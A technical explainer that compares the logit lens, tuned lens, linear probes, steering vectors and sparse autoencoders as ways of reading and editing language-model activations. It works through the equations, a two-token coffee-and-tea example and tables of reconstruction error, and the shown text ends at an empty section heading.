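# Comparing logit lens, tuned lens, linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders as tools for causal intervention in language models

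## Reading and writing a language model's activations

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. For each word or word fragment in its input, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. These carry a lot of information about the text, such as which language it is in, whether its tone is friendly, or whether a statement in it is true. Over the past decade, researchers have built several tools for reading activations, for example to estimate whether a text concerns Paris. The same tools can also be used for writing activations, which means deliberately editing them, for example so that the model goes on to discuss Paris. Most of this work uses five tools: the logit lens, the tuned lens, linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders. Researchers disagree about which of them is best for writing.

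### From tokens to scores

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in many of the experiments, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. It looks up a vector of 2,304 numbers for each token and passes these vectors through 26 layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

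A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it on. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, writes the step as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + blockₗ(hₗ₋₁)

where hₗ is the activation after layer l, h₀ is the vector first looked up for the token, and "block" stands for the attention module and the MLP together. The running sum is the residual stream. After layer 10 it holds the original token vector plus everything that ten layers have added, which is why Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a communication channel that all the components share.

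The vector has the same length at every layer, so a matrix built for the last layer can also multiply the activation at any earlier one. A vector that a researcher adds at layer 10 stays in this sum, and the later layers take it as part of their input. Those layers may amplify it, cancel it or leave it unchanged, and the equation does not determine which.

After the last layer the model normalises the activation. Llama, Gemma and Mistral models use root-mean-square normalisation, or RMSNorm, which acts on each coordinate xᵢ of a vector x of length d:

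RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²)/d + ε)

Here gᵢ is a learned scale for that coordinate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (GPT-2 and some other older models use LayerNorm, a related method that also subtracts the mean.) The division removes the vector's overall size, so doubling every coordinate hardly changes the result. Each block applies a similar normalisation to its own input, which the equation for the residual stream leaves out. The size of an edit therefore matters only relative to the size of the activation it is added to, and a vector that greatly changes the direction of a short activation may barely change that of a long one.

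The last step multiplies the normalised activation by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W_U · RMSNorm(h_L)

where L is the number of layers. Each logit is a score, the dot product of one token's row with the activation. A further function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities, the model draws a token from them, and the whole computation runs again with that token added to the text.

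### Concepts as directions

All five tools rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. The idea predates current language models. In 2013, researchers noticed that in a recurrent network's word vectors, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if the same offset separated male words from female ones. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues.

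Barez and colleagues state the linear representation hypothesis as two claims about φ, the direction for a concept. The first is that we can read roughly how strongly the concept is present in an activation by taking its dot product with φ. The second is that we can edit the activation by adding a multiple of φ, which pushes the model's behaviour toward the concept. Lee and colleagues report that Park and colleagues (2024) unified the two claims in a theorem, so that one vector serves for both reading and editing under a suitable inner product (a way of measuring angles). But the theorem covers only the last layer, just before the unembedding matrix, and most edits are made in earlier layers.

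Geometry gives another reason for caution, because a vector that reads one concept perfectly can change others when it is added to an activation. Many researchers suspect that models store far more concepts than an activation has dimensions, in which case the vectors representing them cannot all be perpendicular. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore gives each concept two vectors, one that represents it and one that reads it out. Suppose, in two dimensions, that a model represents "cat" by adding (1, 0) and "happy" by adding (0.6, 0.8). A vector that reads "cat" and ignores "happy" has to be perpendicular to the "happy" vector, as (1, −0.75) is. But adding (1, −0.75) to an activation is the same as adding about 1.6 times the "cat" vector and subtracting about 0.9 times the "happy" vector.

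Not all concepts lie along straight lines, and Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples. Days of the week and months of the year lie on circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The numbers in two-digit sums lie on a spiral in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, and a small recurrent network stores a token's position in concentric shells. For some relations, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, researchers looked for a linear representation in two models and found none, though the same models represent the relation between countries and capitals linearly.

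However, a failed search for a linear representation can mislead, because the network may linearly represent a slightly different concept from the one tested. In a network trained to play the board game Othello, linear probes reached only 62 to 75% accuracy when classifying whether a square held a black or a white piece. They reached 99% when classifying whether the piece belonged to the player about to move.

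*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim, that every feature has a clean linear direction, "almost certainly false" for language models, but grants that directions approximate many human concepts well over a useful range. The evidence here seems to support both judgments. The weaker claim is enough to make the tools worth trying, though a direction may not approximate any particular concept well.

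### Information that a model holds and does not use

A model may have a clear direction for a concept without using it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) give a clear example in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, a tiny network that takes three numbers and outputs their sum. It has three internal units. The first holds the sum of the first two numbers, the second holds the third number, and the third holds the sum of all three. The output copies the third unit and gives the other two a weight of zero.

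When the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first unit recovers the sum of the first two numbers perfectly on every input, but the network does not compute its output by adding the third number to the value in that unit. If it did, overwriting the unit with 9, the value it would take if the first two inputs were 4 and 5, would change the output to 12, but the output stays at 6.

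Geiger and colleagues built that network to make a point. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same effect in a trained model, BERT, an early model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear classifier to detect a grammatical property in the final activations, deleted the direction it had found, and repeated this until no classifier could beat guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. The 's accuracy did not indicate which properties mattered for word prediction. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for guessing, yet deleting that information left word prediction accuracy at its original 94%. Deleting fine-grained part-of-speech information cut it to 12%, while deleting an equal number of random directions cut it only to 56%.

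These figures come from inputs in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, deleting information about where phrases begin lowered BERT's accuracy by a little under one percentage point. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, and that a probe on the final layer detects only what remains. Calling this information "unused" therefore means only that BERT doesn't use it from that layer onward.

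Activations can also contain unused information from the input. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained pre-transformer networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task, but probes still recovered it with about 80% accuracy. Most of the tense information seems to have come from pretrained word vectors, because accuracy fell to around 60%, against a chance level of 50%, in networks that started from random vectors.

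Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that replacing certain middle-layer activations in image models that count objects changed the models' answers, even though probes could recover little about the count from those activations.

### Why an edit is a causal test

A probe's accuracy reflects a correlation between activations and labels, both of which depend on the input text. In the adding network, the first two numbers determine the first unit and also help determine the output, so the unit and the output are correlated even though neither affects the other. An edit breaks this link because the researcher changes one activation while keeping the prompt and the model's weights the same, so any difference in the output comes from the edit. Geiger and colleagues point out that a neural network is a closed system in which every variable can be inspected, so it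 has none of the hidden causes that complicate fields such as epidemiology.

The standard experiment of this kind is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on one prompt ("The Louvre is in"), saves an activation, and substitutes it for the corresponding activation during a run on another prompt ("The Colosseum is in"). If the answer moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", the saved activation carries information about the landmark that the model uses to answer.

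Patching replaces a whole activation at once, so it can show where information is located but not which direction represents it. It also can't write a concept into the activations without a suitable second prompt. The five tools are meant to fill these gaps, but the cautions that apply to patching apply to them too. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that a result holds only for the kind of prompts tested, and that showing an activation is sufficient for a behaviour differs from showing it is necessary. If either of two components can produce an answer alone, removing one changes nothing, though restoring either one in a damaged run brings the answer back. Adding a concept's direction tests sufficiency, and deleting it tests necessity. A large enough edit can also push the activation to values that no real text would produce, and the output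 may then be better evidence of how the model behaves when broken than of how it normally works.

### The five tools

Linear probes are the oldest of the five tools. In 2016 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained linear classifiers on the activations of deep networks to track how information changes from layer to layer. Computational linguists had begun similar work on word representations a year earlier. A probe's weights form a vector that a researcher can add to an activation.

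The logit lens, introduced in 2020 by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to an intermediate activation, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary without any training. The tuned lens, introduced by Belrose and colleagues in 2023, adds a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) for each layer, because intermediate layers may not represent information in the form the unembedding matrix requires.

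Steering vectors were first used to write to a model's activations. Turner and colleagues' 2023 method, activation addition, takes the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and adds it to its activations during later runs. The most common method today, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it.

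A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents an activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands or millions. It learns these features without labels, so a person or another model must work out what each one means. SAEs draw on decades of work on sparse coding, and two groups applied them to language models in 2023. They became widely known in 2024, when researchers at Anthropic increased the activation of a single feature in Claude 3 Sonnet and the model's answers shifted toward the Golden Gate Bridge.

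Of the four tools designed for reading activations, only the SAE came with a way to convert its features back into an activation. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) had to construct one for the logit lens and tuned lens in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* before they could compare them as tools for writing activations.

### Where the views part

Bhalla and colleagues preferred the lenses for simple, concrete concepts, and vocabulary lenses have the advantage that every direction already has a word attached. Others prefer directions learned from labelled examples, which can capture a concept that no single token names. Defenders of SAEs reply that poor results reflect poorly chosen features, and that SAEs work well for writing activations once researchers select features for their effect on the output. The Jacobian lens, a newer proposal by Gurnee and colleagues (2026),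 builds that effect into the tool itself by averaging how small changes at one layer alter the final activation. Sceptics argue that a plain instruction in the prompt controls a model better than any of these edits, and that the edits are properly used to test explanations. Most of the evidence comes from open models of up to about 12 billion parameters, so it gives weaker support for any of these positions when applied to the largest commercial systems.

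Much of the disagreement is about whether the vector that reads a concept best also writes it best. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) reports probes that accurately decode a quantity along directions where editing the activations barely changes the output.

The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. Billa found that edits for factual concepts had no effect at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B but worked near the last layer, so the results of comparing tools at one fixed layer may reflect the choice of layer rather than differences between the tools.

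The multiplier α sets the strength of an edit. A weak edit changes nothing, and a strong one can ruin the text. Bhalla and colleagues warn that the same α produces quite different amounts of change in different tools, so they compare the tools by how far each edit moves the activation.

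## How each of the five tools turns a reading into an edit

The five tools come from separate lines of research, and Barez and colleagues cover them in three different parts of their survey. Their readings look nothing alike. A lens gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, a linear probe gives one probability, and a sparse autoencoder gives thousands of feature activations, most of them zero. To compare the tools as ways of editing, Bhalla and colleagues put them into one scheme with three steps:

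1. Read: z = σ(xD)
2. Edit: change one entry of z, which gives z′
3. Decode: x̂′ = z′D⁻¹

Here x is the activation, written as a row of numbers, and D is a matrix with one column for each concept the tool covers. Their product is a list of scores, one per concept. The function σ differs between tools, and for the lenses it leaves the scores unchanged. After the third step, the model continues running from x̂′ instead of x.

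Decoding is the hard part, because D is almost never a square matrix with an exact inverse. Probes and steering vectors avoid the problem by adding a vector v straight to the activation:

x̂′ = x + αv

For the lenses and the SAE, someone has to choose a new value for the edited entry. A constant would be a poor choice, since scores that are large for one token or prompt may be small for another. Bhalla and colleagues instead tie the new value to the largest score in the list:

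zᵢ′ = α · max(z)

With α above 1, concept i gets the highest entry in z′, provided that the largest score was positive to begin with.

At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, Bhalla and colleagues used α values from 100 to 230 for the logit lens, 200 to 350 for probes, 3 to 6 for steering vectors and 1 to 5 for SAEs. To put the edits on one scale they measure the normalised edit distance, which is the length of the change divided by the length of the original activation:

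‖x̂′ − x‖ / ‖x‖

This section uses one small example for all five tools. Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers and its vocabulary has only two tokens, "coffee" with unembedding row (1, 0) and "tea" with row (0, 1). We ignore normalisation and any later layers, so the activation's two coordinates are also the two tokens' scores. At x = (3, 4), which has length 5, coffee scores 3 and tea scores 4, so the model's top token is "tea". The aim is to make the model write "coffee".

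### The logit lens

For the logit lens, D is the model's unembedding matrix, with one column per token in this notation. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that the lens's reading is what the model would output if every remaining layer added zero to the residual stream. Bhalla and colleagues leave out the final normalisation, which would be awkward to undo because it discards the activation's length.

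In the small example, the reading is z = (3, 4). The largest score is 4, so with α = 1.5 the coffee score becomes 6 and z′ = (6, 4). The unembedding matrix is the identity, so decoding gives x̂′ = (6, 4), and coffee now scores higher than tea. The activation moves by 3, and the normalised edit distance is 3/5 = 0.6.

Real unembedding matrices are far from square. Gemma-2-2B's matrix turns an activation of 2,304 numbers into about 256,000 scores, so most lists of 256,000 scores do not correspond to any activation. Raising one score while holding the others fixed almost certainly produces such a list. A pseudo-inverse returns the activation whose scores are closest to the list, measured by the sum of squared differences. Bhalla and colleagues use a low-rank pseudo-inverse because the ordinary one is numerically unstable. The ordinary one divides by how much the matrix stretches each direction,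 and this matrix barely stretches some of them. The low-rank version drops those directions.

The pseudo-inverse also determines the direction of the edit. The lens computes the score for "coffee" with that token's unembedding vector, but the edit uses a different vector, corrected for the overlap between "coffee" and the rest of the vocabulary. This vector raises the "coffee" score while changing the other scores as little as possible.

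It also produces only a small part of the requested increase, because the pseudo-inverse has to fit one changed score together with some 256,000 unchanged ones. Averaged over the vocabulary, the fraction of the increase that remains is at most the number of coordinates in an activation divided by the number of tokens. This limit, which applies to least-squares fits in general, is about 0.9% for Gemma-2-2B, 1.5% for GPT-2 small and 13% for Llama-2-7B, whose vocabulary is much smaller. The multipliers that Bhalla and colleagues used are generally larger where the limit is lower: 100 to 230 for Gemma, 50 to 130 for GPT-2 small, and 0.5 to 19 for Llama. An α of 1.5 therefore makes "coffee" the highest entry in the edited list, but in a real model "coffee" would usually not be the highest score of the decoded activation. The small example doesn't show this because its matrix is square.

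This tool can edit only concepts that a token names, because other concepts have no column in D. Bhalla and colleagues therefore could not use it to make a model answer in French. For religious language, they chose and edited ten tokens, including "Christ", "Allah" and "holy".

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens because the logit lens often gives a poor reading. In two of the models they examined, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average probabilities diverged from the model's real ones by 4 to 5 bits. On the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differ by 0.0068 bits.

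They trace the trouble to two causes and correct each. The updates from later layers do not average out to zero, so the tuned lens adds a constant vector b in their place. And the layout of information drifts from layer to layer, so it multiplies the activation by a matrix A that converts one layer's layout into the final layer's:

TunedLens(x) = LogitLens(Ax + b)

In this formula x is a column of numbers. Each layer has its own A and b. To train them, Belrose and colleagues freeze the model, run it on ordinary text and compare two sets of probabilities at every position: p, the model's final output, and q, the output of the lens at the layer in question. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

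Σ p(token) · log( p(token) / q(token) )

summed over the vocabulary, which is zero when the two agree. A starts as the identity matrix, so training begins from something close to the logit lens and improves on it.

The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction rather than the actual next word. This training target doesn't reward the lens for learning facts about language that the model itself lacks, which is a known problem with probes. It also requires no labeling.

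Training takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, or about 66 million in total. For a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, at each layer A would hold about 5 million numbers, while a new unembedding matrix would hold 590 million. A lens trained on one model works on fine-tuned versions of it. Belrose and colleagues moved one from LLaMA 13B to the chat model Vicuna 13B with little loss. They trained lenses for models of up to 20 billion parameters, though *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most existing logit lens software is practical only below about 10 billion.

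The edit works as before, except that the decoder is now the pseudo-inverse of A and the unembedding matrix combined. Suppose that in the small example b is zero and A is

[[1, 0.5], [0, 1]]

which adds half of the second coordinate to the first. The lens reads (3, 4) as (5, 4), so coffee is already ahead in its reading. With α = 1.5 the coffee score rises from 5 to 7.5. Undoing A means subtracting half of the second coordinate again, and 7.5 − 2 = 5.5, so x̂′ = (5.5, 4). The edit distance is 2.5/5 = 0.5, and coffee wins.

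A tuned lens trained on the two-token model would learn the identity, since there are no later layers to approximate. The matrix above belongs to an imaginary model whose later layers move half of the second coordinate into the first. In a real model, training only makes A good at predicting outputs from the activations that ordinary text produces. The loss doesn't measure how the later layers respond when someone changes the activation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, which accounts for that response by replacing A with the average derivative of later final-layer activations.

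### Linear probes

A probe covers a single concept, so D shrinks to one column, w. The probe turns its score into a probability with the sigmoid function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Its training data are activations with labels, where y is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. Training adjusts w and the number b to minimise the logistic loss, also called binary cross-entropy, averaged over the examples:

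−[ y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

The loss is far higher for a confident wrong answer than for a hesitant one. The labels are often crude. For example, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares steering methods on two Gemma models, gives every token the label of the text it belongs to, so "the" in a passage about coffee counts as an example of coffee.

One probability cannot restore an activation of 2,304 numbers, and the edit does not require it to. The researcher adds the probe's own weights to the activation:

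x̂′ = x + αw

Adding αw to the activation x raises the probe's score w·x at that point by α times the squared length of w, regardless of what the model does afterward. A higher probe score after the edit is therefore not evidence that the edit succeeded.

A probe's high accuracy is also weak evidence that the model uses the direction the probe found. Bhalla and colleagues trained their probes on 200 pairs of sentences, one with the concept and one without. Every probe reached 100% accuracy on both training and test sentences, for every model and topic. With a few hundred sentences and thousands of coordinates, many directions can separate the two groups perfectly, and the logistic loss has no term that favours the one the model uses. Wu and colleagues add such a term in their method, ReFT-r1, which trains one direction jointly for detection and steering.

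### Steering vectors

The usual steering vector, the difference in means, needs no optimisation. In symbols, with x⁺ for activations on texts that contain the concept and x⁻ for activations on texts that do not:

v = mean(x⁺) − mean(x⁻)

The edit is x̂′ = x + αv. Wu and colleagues also use v to read activations. They scale it to length 1 and use its dot product with an activation as the score for the concept.

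Most of the skill goes into choosing the texts, because v contains every average difference between the two groups, whether anyone intended it or not. The single pair of prompts in activation addition left a lot of noise. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds of pairs and made the two members of each pair nearly identical. Each pair repeats one multiple-choice question, such as whether the model consents to a change in how it speaks. One copy ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the letter of the answer that shows its opposite. They record the activation at that letter and average the differences:

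v = (1/N) · Σ [ x(question, positive answer) − x(question, negative answer) ]

Averaging the paired differences gives the same vector as subtracting one group's mean from the other's. Pairing helps because both groups then contain the same questions, so their topic and wording cancel. The answer letters cancel only if "A" matches the behaviour about as often as "B" does. Otherwise the vector partly encodes the difference between the letters.

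Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token position after the user's prompt, with a positive α to strengthen the behaviour and a negative one to weaken it. Computing the vector requires only forward passes and takes less than five minutes on a single GPU.

This design suits behaviours that fit a multiple-choice question. For topics such as coffee or yoga, Bhalla and colleagues got much better vectors by averaging over all the tokens of each sentence, since the topic can appear anywhere in it. Wu and colleagues use 144 examples per concept, half positive and half negative, without pairing them closely. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts to include the concept, and the model they planned to steer wrote the negative ones without special instructions. The difference between the two groups may therefore reflect how the two models write as well as the concept.

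In the small example, suppose the coffee texts yield a vector of length 1, v = (0.8, 0.6). Adding it with α = 3 gives (3, 4) + (2.4, 1.8) = (5.4, 5.8). The edit distance is 0.6, the same as for the logit lens, but tea still ranks above coffee.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE learns both directions of the scheme, an encoder for reading and a decoder for writing. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained the SAEs that most of the comparisons on Gemma models use. Their encoder computes

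f = JumpReLU(xW_enc + b_enc)

JumpReLU compares each number with a threshold, which training sets separately for each feature. It keeps the number if it lies above the threshold and replaces it with zero if it does not. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a constant plus a weighted sum of directions, one per feature:

x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ is its decoder direction. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty λ for every feature that is not zero:

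‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active features)

A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the work behind the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, used an older method that has no thresholds and penalizes the size of feature activations instead of the number of active features. This method systematically underestimates how strongly features are active, because shrinking their activations lowers the penalty. JumpReLU with a penalty on the number of active features does not reward shrinking them. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) compared JumpReLU with two other designs on Gemma-2-9B and found that its reconstructions were as good or better at any given number of active features.

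A sparse autoencoder has separate encoder and decoder vectors for each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the encoder as detecting a concept and the decoder as generating it, so they use the decoder direction to represent the feature. The lenses also read with one vector and write with another. Probes and steering vectors use the same vector for both, so they depend more on the assumption that a good reading direction is also a good writing direction.

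The standard edit is clamping, which fixes a feature at a chosen value c. Jørgensen and Hansen, following Templeton and colleagues, write it out in four steps:

1. Encode x to get the feature activations f, and decode them to get x̂.
2. Save the part of the activation that the SAE missed, e = x − x̂.
3. Replace fᵢ with c and leave every other feature alone.
4. Decode again, and add e back.

The decoder is linear, so everything cancels except the change to the one feature:

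x̂′ = x + (c − fᵢ) · dᵢ

Clamping with the error added back therefore adds a multiple of dᵢ to the activation, and the multiple varies from token to token. If c is 100, a token where the feature is at 0 gets 100dᵢ, and a token where it is at 60 gets 40dᵢ. Wu and colleagues skip the reconstruction and add the same αdᵢ to every token, which would take the second token to 160 if α were also 100. The two methods agree wherever the feature is off, as it is for most tokens. They differ most when removing a concept, because clamping to zero subtracts exactly as much of dᵢ as the SAE detected at each token.

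Templeton and colleagues set c to a multiple of the feature's own highest activation, using 10 times the maximum for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. For a feature that responds to errors in code, 3 times the maximum made Claude 3 Sonnet produce an error message for correct code, and minus 5 times made it give the output that buggy code would have produced without the bug. An SAE's encoder never outputs a negative activation and rarely if ever outputs ten times the usual maximum, so these edits lie well outside the data on which the SAE was trained. Bhalla and colleagues instead base c on the largest activation of any feature on the same token.

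In the small example, a coffee feature has decoder direction (0.6, 0.8). Raising it by 3, with the error added back, changes the activation from (3, 4) to (3, 4) + (1.8, 2.4) = (4.8, 6.4). Lieberum and colleagues keep every decoder direction at length 1, so raising a feature by 3 moves the activation by 3, which is again 0.6 of its original length of 5. Tea's lead grows from 1 to 1.6.

SAEs learn from unlabelled text, so they cover a wide range of concepts, but users can't choose those concepts in advance. Bhalla and colleagues searched for features by label on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring them. They found none for yoga or football in the GPT-2 small SAE, and the closest football feature for Gemma-2-2B was labelled "references to football and baseball contexts". The size of an SAE's dictionary can also overstate how many features are active in practice. Templeton and colleagues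 trained an SAE with 34 million features, and about 65% of them never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens.

Training SAEs takes far more computing power than the other tools do. Each Gemma Scope SAE was trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens, at least 60 times as many as a tuned lens. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 of them, saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, and used over 20% of the computing power that went into training GPT-3. They then released the weights, so anyone who works on a Gemma 2 model can skip almost all of this work. Someone with a different model may have to train new SAEs. Templeton and colleagues studied one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and they think that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model did.

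### What the reconstruction loses

Any tool that decodes a whole activation from its reading can damage the activation before anyone edits it. The reconstruction error measures this damage as ‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖, the normalised edit distance of an edit that changes nothing. Bhalla and colleagues report these values:

| Tool | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.00005 |
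| Tuned lens | 0.32 | not measured | 0.005 |
| SAE | 1.64 | 0.38 | not measured |

Replacing the activation with zeros would give an error of 1, so by this measure the SAE for GPT-2 small did worse than deleting the activation. For the logit lens, an ordinary pseudo-inverse would reconstruct the unedited activation almost perfectly, as it seems to have done for Llama. The larger errors presumably come from the directions that the low-rank pseudo-inverse drops.

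Bhalla and colleagues do not add the error back for either the lenses or the SAEs. That is reasonable if they want to test how well the tool explains the activation. An explanation that captured everything the model needs could replace the activation, and adding the error back would hide whatever the explanation left out. Discarding part of the activation has no benefit for someone who only wants to steer the text, and Jørgensen and Hansen keep that part. A researcher could do the same with a lens by adding x̂′ − x̂ to the original activation.

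The choice affects the edit distances. In one example from Bhalla and colleagues, a logit lens edit that brings yoga into Gemma-2-2B's text has a distance of 0.6. The average distance with no edit is 0.52, so most of the 0.6 may be reconstruction error. A steering vector's distance starts from zero. Comparing the methods at equal distances therefore puts the lens and SAE at a disadvantage, because they make a smaller deliberate change than the steering vector.

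A large reconstruction error doesn't necessarily do much harm to the model. Bhalla and colleagues found that text generated from unedited reconstructions was generally as coherent as normal text, despite the large errors in the table. One possible reason is that the error measure counts any change in the activation's length, which later normalisations partly remove. Lieberum and colleagues prefer to measure the harm directly, as the rise in the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation. By that measure, SAEs on the residual stream do more damage than SAEs on the outputs of single attention or MLP modules, though they miss a similar share of the variance. Lieberum and colleagues suspect this is because every later layer depends on the residual stream, while one module's output is only a small part of it.

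### Equal edits with different results

The edits to the two-token model, side by side, come out as follows:

| Edit | New activation (coffee, tea) | Edit distance | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 0 | tea |
| Logit lens, α = 1.5 | (6, 4) | 0.6 | coffee |
| Tuned lens, α = 1.5 | (5.5, 4) | 0.5 | coffee |
| Steering vector, α = 3 | (5.4, 5.8) | 0.6 | tea |
| SAE feature, raised by 3 | (4.8, 6.4) | 0.6 | tea |

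Only the lens edits make coffee the top token, because they target an output token's score and work backwards to an activation. In a model with no later layers, this is almost certain to work. The steering vector came from texts about coffee, which also mention cups, cafés and tea, so it raises the scores of both coffee and tea. It favours coffee slightly and would make it the top token at any α above 5, but that would move the activation by more than the activation's own length.

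No increase in the SAE feature would do so, because its direction (0.6, 0.8) happens to be the direction of x. The edit only makes the activation 1.6 times longer. If the model had a final RMSNorm, the edit would have practically no effect on the output, even though it moves the activation as far as the logit lens edit does.

A different target would change the ranking. If the negative texts had been about tea, the steering vector might have been (0.8, −0.6), and three units of it would have given (5.4, 2.2), putting coffee well ahead. If the aim were a passage about hot drinks in general, the original vector would be the better edit because it raises both words.

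The same issue arises in real comparisons. For simple topics, Bhalla and colleagues count an edit as successful when the topic's word or phrase appears in the output, and lens edits are designed to do something close to that. They also found that lens and SAE edits for the same topic point in nearly perpendicular directions, even when both succeed. They suggest that lenses capture what the model is about to output, while SAEs, probes and steering vectors tend to capture the input it has already processed.

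The tools also differ in what a researcher must supply before making any edit:

| Tool | Training data | Range of concepts | Inverse | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Single tokens in the vocabulary | Low-rank pseudo-inverse of the unembedding matrix | One matrix computation per model |
| Tuned lens | About 66 million tokens of unlabelled text | Single tokens in the vocabulary | Pseudo-inverse of the learned map and the unembedding matrix combined | A short training run, with one map per layer |
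| Linear probe | Usually a few hundred labelled examples per concept | Any concept with labelled examples | Not needed, since the edit adds αw | A small classifier per concept and layer |
| Steering vector | Usually a few hundred contrasting texts per concept | Any concept with contrasting texts | Not needed, since the edit adds αv | Minutes on one GPU |
| Sparse autoencoder | Billions of tokens of unlabelled text, then labels for the features | Whatever features training happens to produce | The learned decoder | Very high to train, low to reuse |

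## The case for vocabulary lenses

The case for vocabulary lenses is that someone who wants a model to write "coffee" should start from the unembedding matrix, which already has a direction for that word. The logit lens needs no examples, so it can't pick up accidental patterns from badly chosen ones. Its directions are already labeled with words, whereas people have to work out what the features of an SAE mean. The tuned lens keeps these labels and takes little extra compute, since Belrose and colleagues can train one for every layer of a model in under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

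### Why a word's direction should produce the word

Suppose a researcher adds αu to the activation of the last token in a prompt, where u is the row of the unembedding matrix for "coffee". If the later layers made the same updates as before, the score for "coffee" would rise by α times the squared length of u, ignoring the final normalisation. Later layers react to edits, but *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) points out that the residual stream can still carry the added vector to the last layer.

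The unembedding matrix can also label directions found by other methods. In Llama 3 and GPT-2, the tokens closest to a steering vector were often words related to the behaviour it was meant to produce. Billa used a logit lens measurement to predict which concepts steering vectors could induce, and the predictions correlated with the steering results at 0.86 to 0.91 across five models.

*MicroLens* (2026) tests the simple edit directly. One task was to make a model name the capital of a different country from the one in the prompt. Pushing the last token's activation along the logit lens direction succeeded for 90% of 79 items from layer 7 onward. On every task, this push succeeded on all items at its best layer, which was between 7 and 9. Pushing along the Jacobian lens direction succeeded on at most 7% of items at those layers, and on the capitals task it did not work until layer 28. *MicroLens*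 proposes that the model has no reasoning left to do at the last token, so the logit lens direction reaches the output almost unchanged.

Bhalla and colleagues' lens edit uses a slightly different vector, because the pseudo-inverse corrects for the overlap between tokens. Raising one token's score by c and decoding the result changes the activation by

c · (W_Uᵀ W_U)⁻¹ u

This correction has some theory behind it. The theorem by Park and colleagues that unifies reading and editing at the last layer relies on a special inner product. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) builds that inner product from Σ, the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. Suppose g is the unembedding direction that leads from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman". *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025)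 explains that the theorem maps g to a matching direction among the activations, which is Σ⁻¹g under the covariance-based inner product.

A lens edit that raises the logits of the female words and lowers those of the male words by the same amount gives a multiple of (W_UᵀW_U)⁻¹g. If the unembedding vectors average to zero, W_UᵀW_U is Σ times the number of tokens, and the lens edit points in the same direction as the theoretical edit. In practice the match is only approximate, because the average is not exactly zero and the low-rank pseudo-inverse drops some directions. At the last layer, the lens still gives something close to the theoretical edit, without any training examples.

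### The first causal tests

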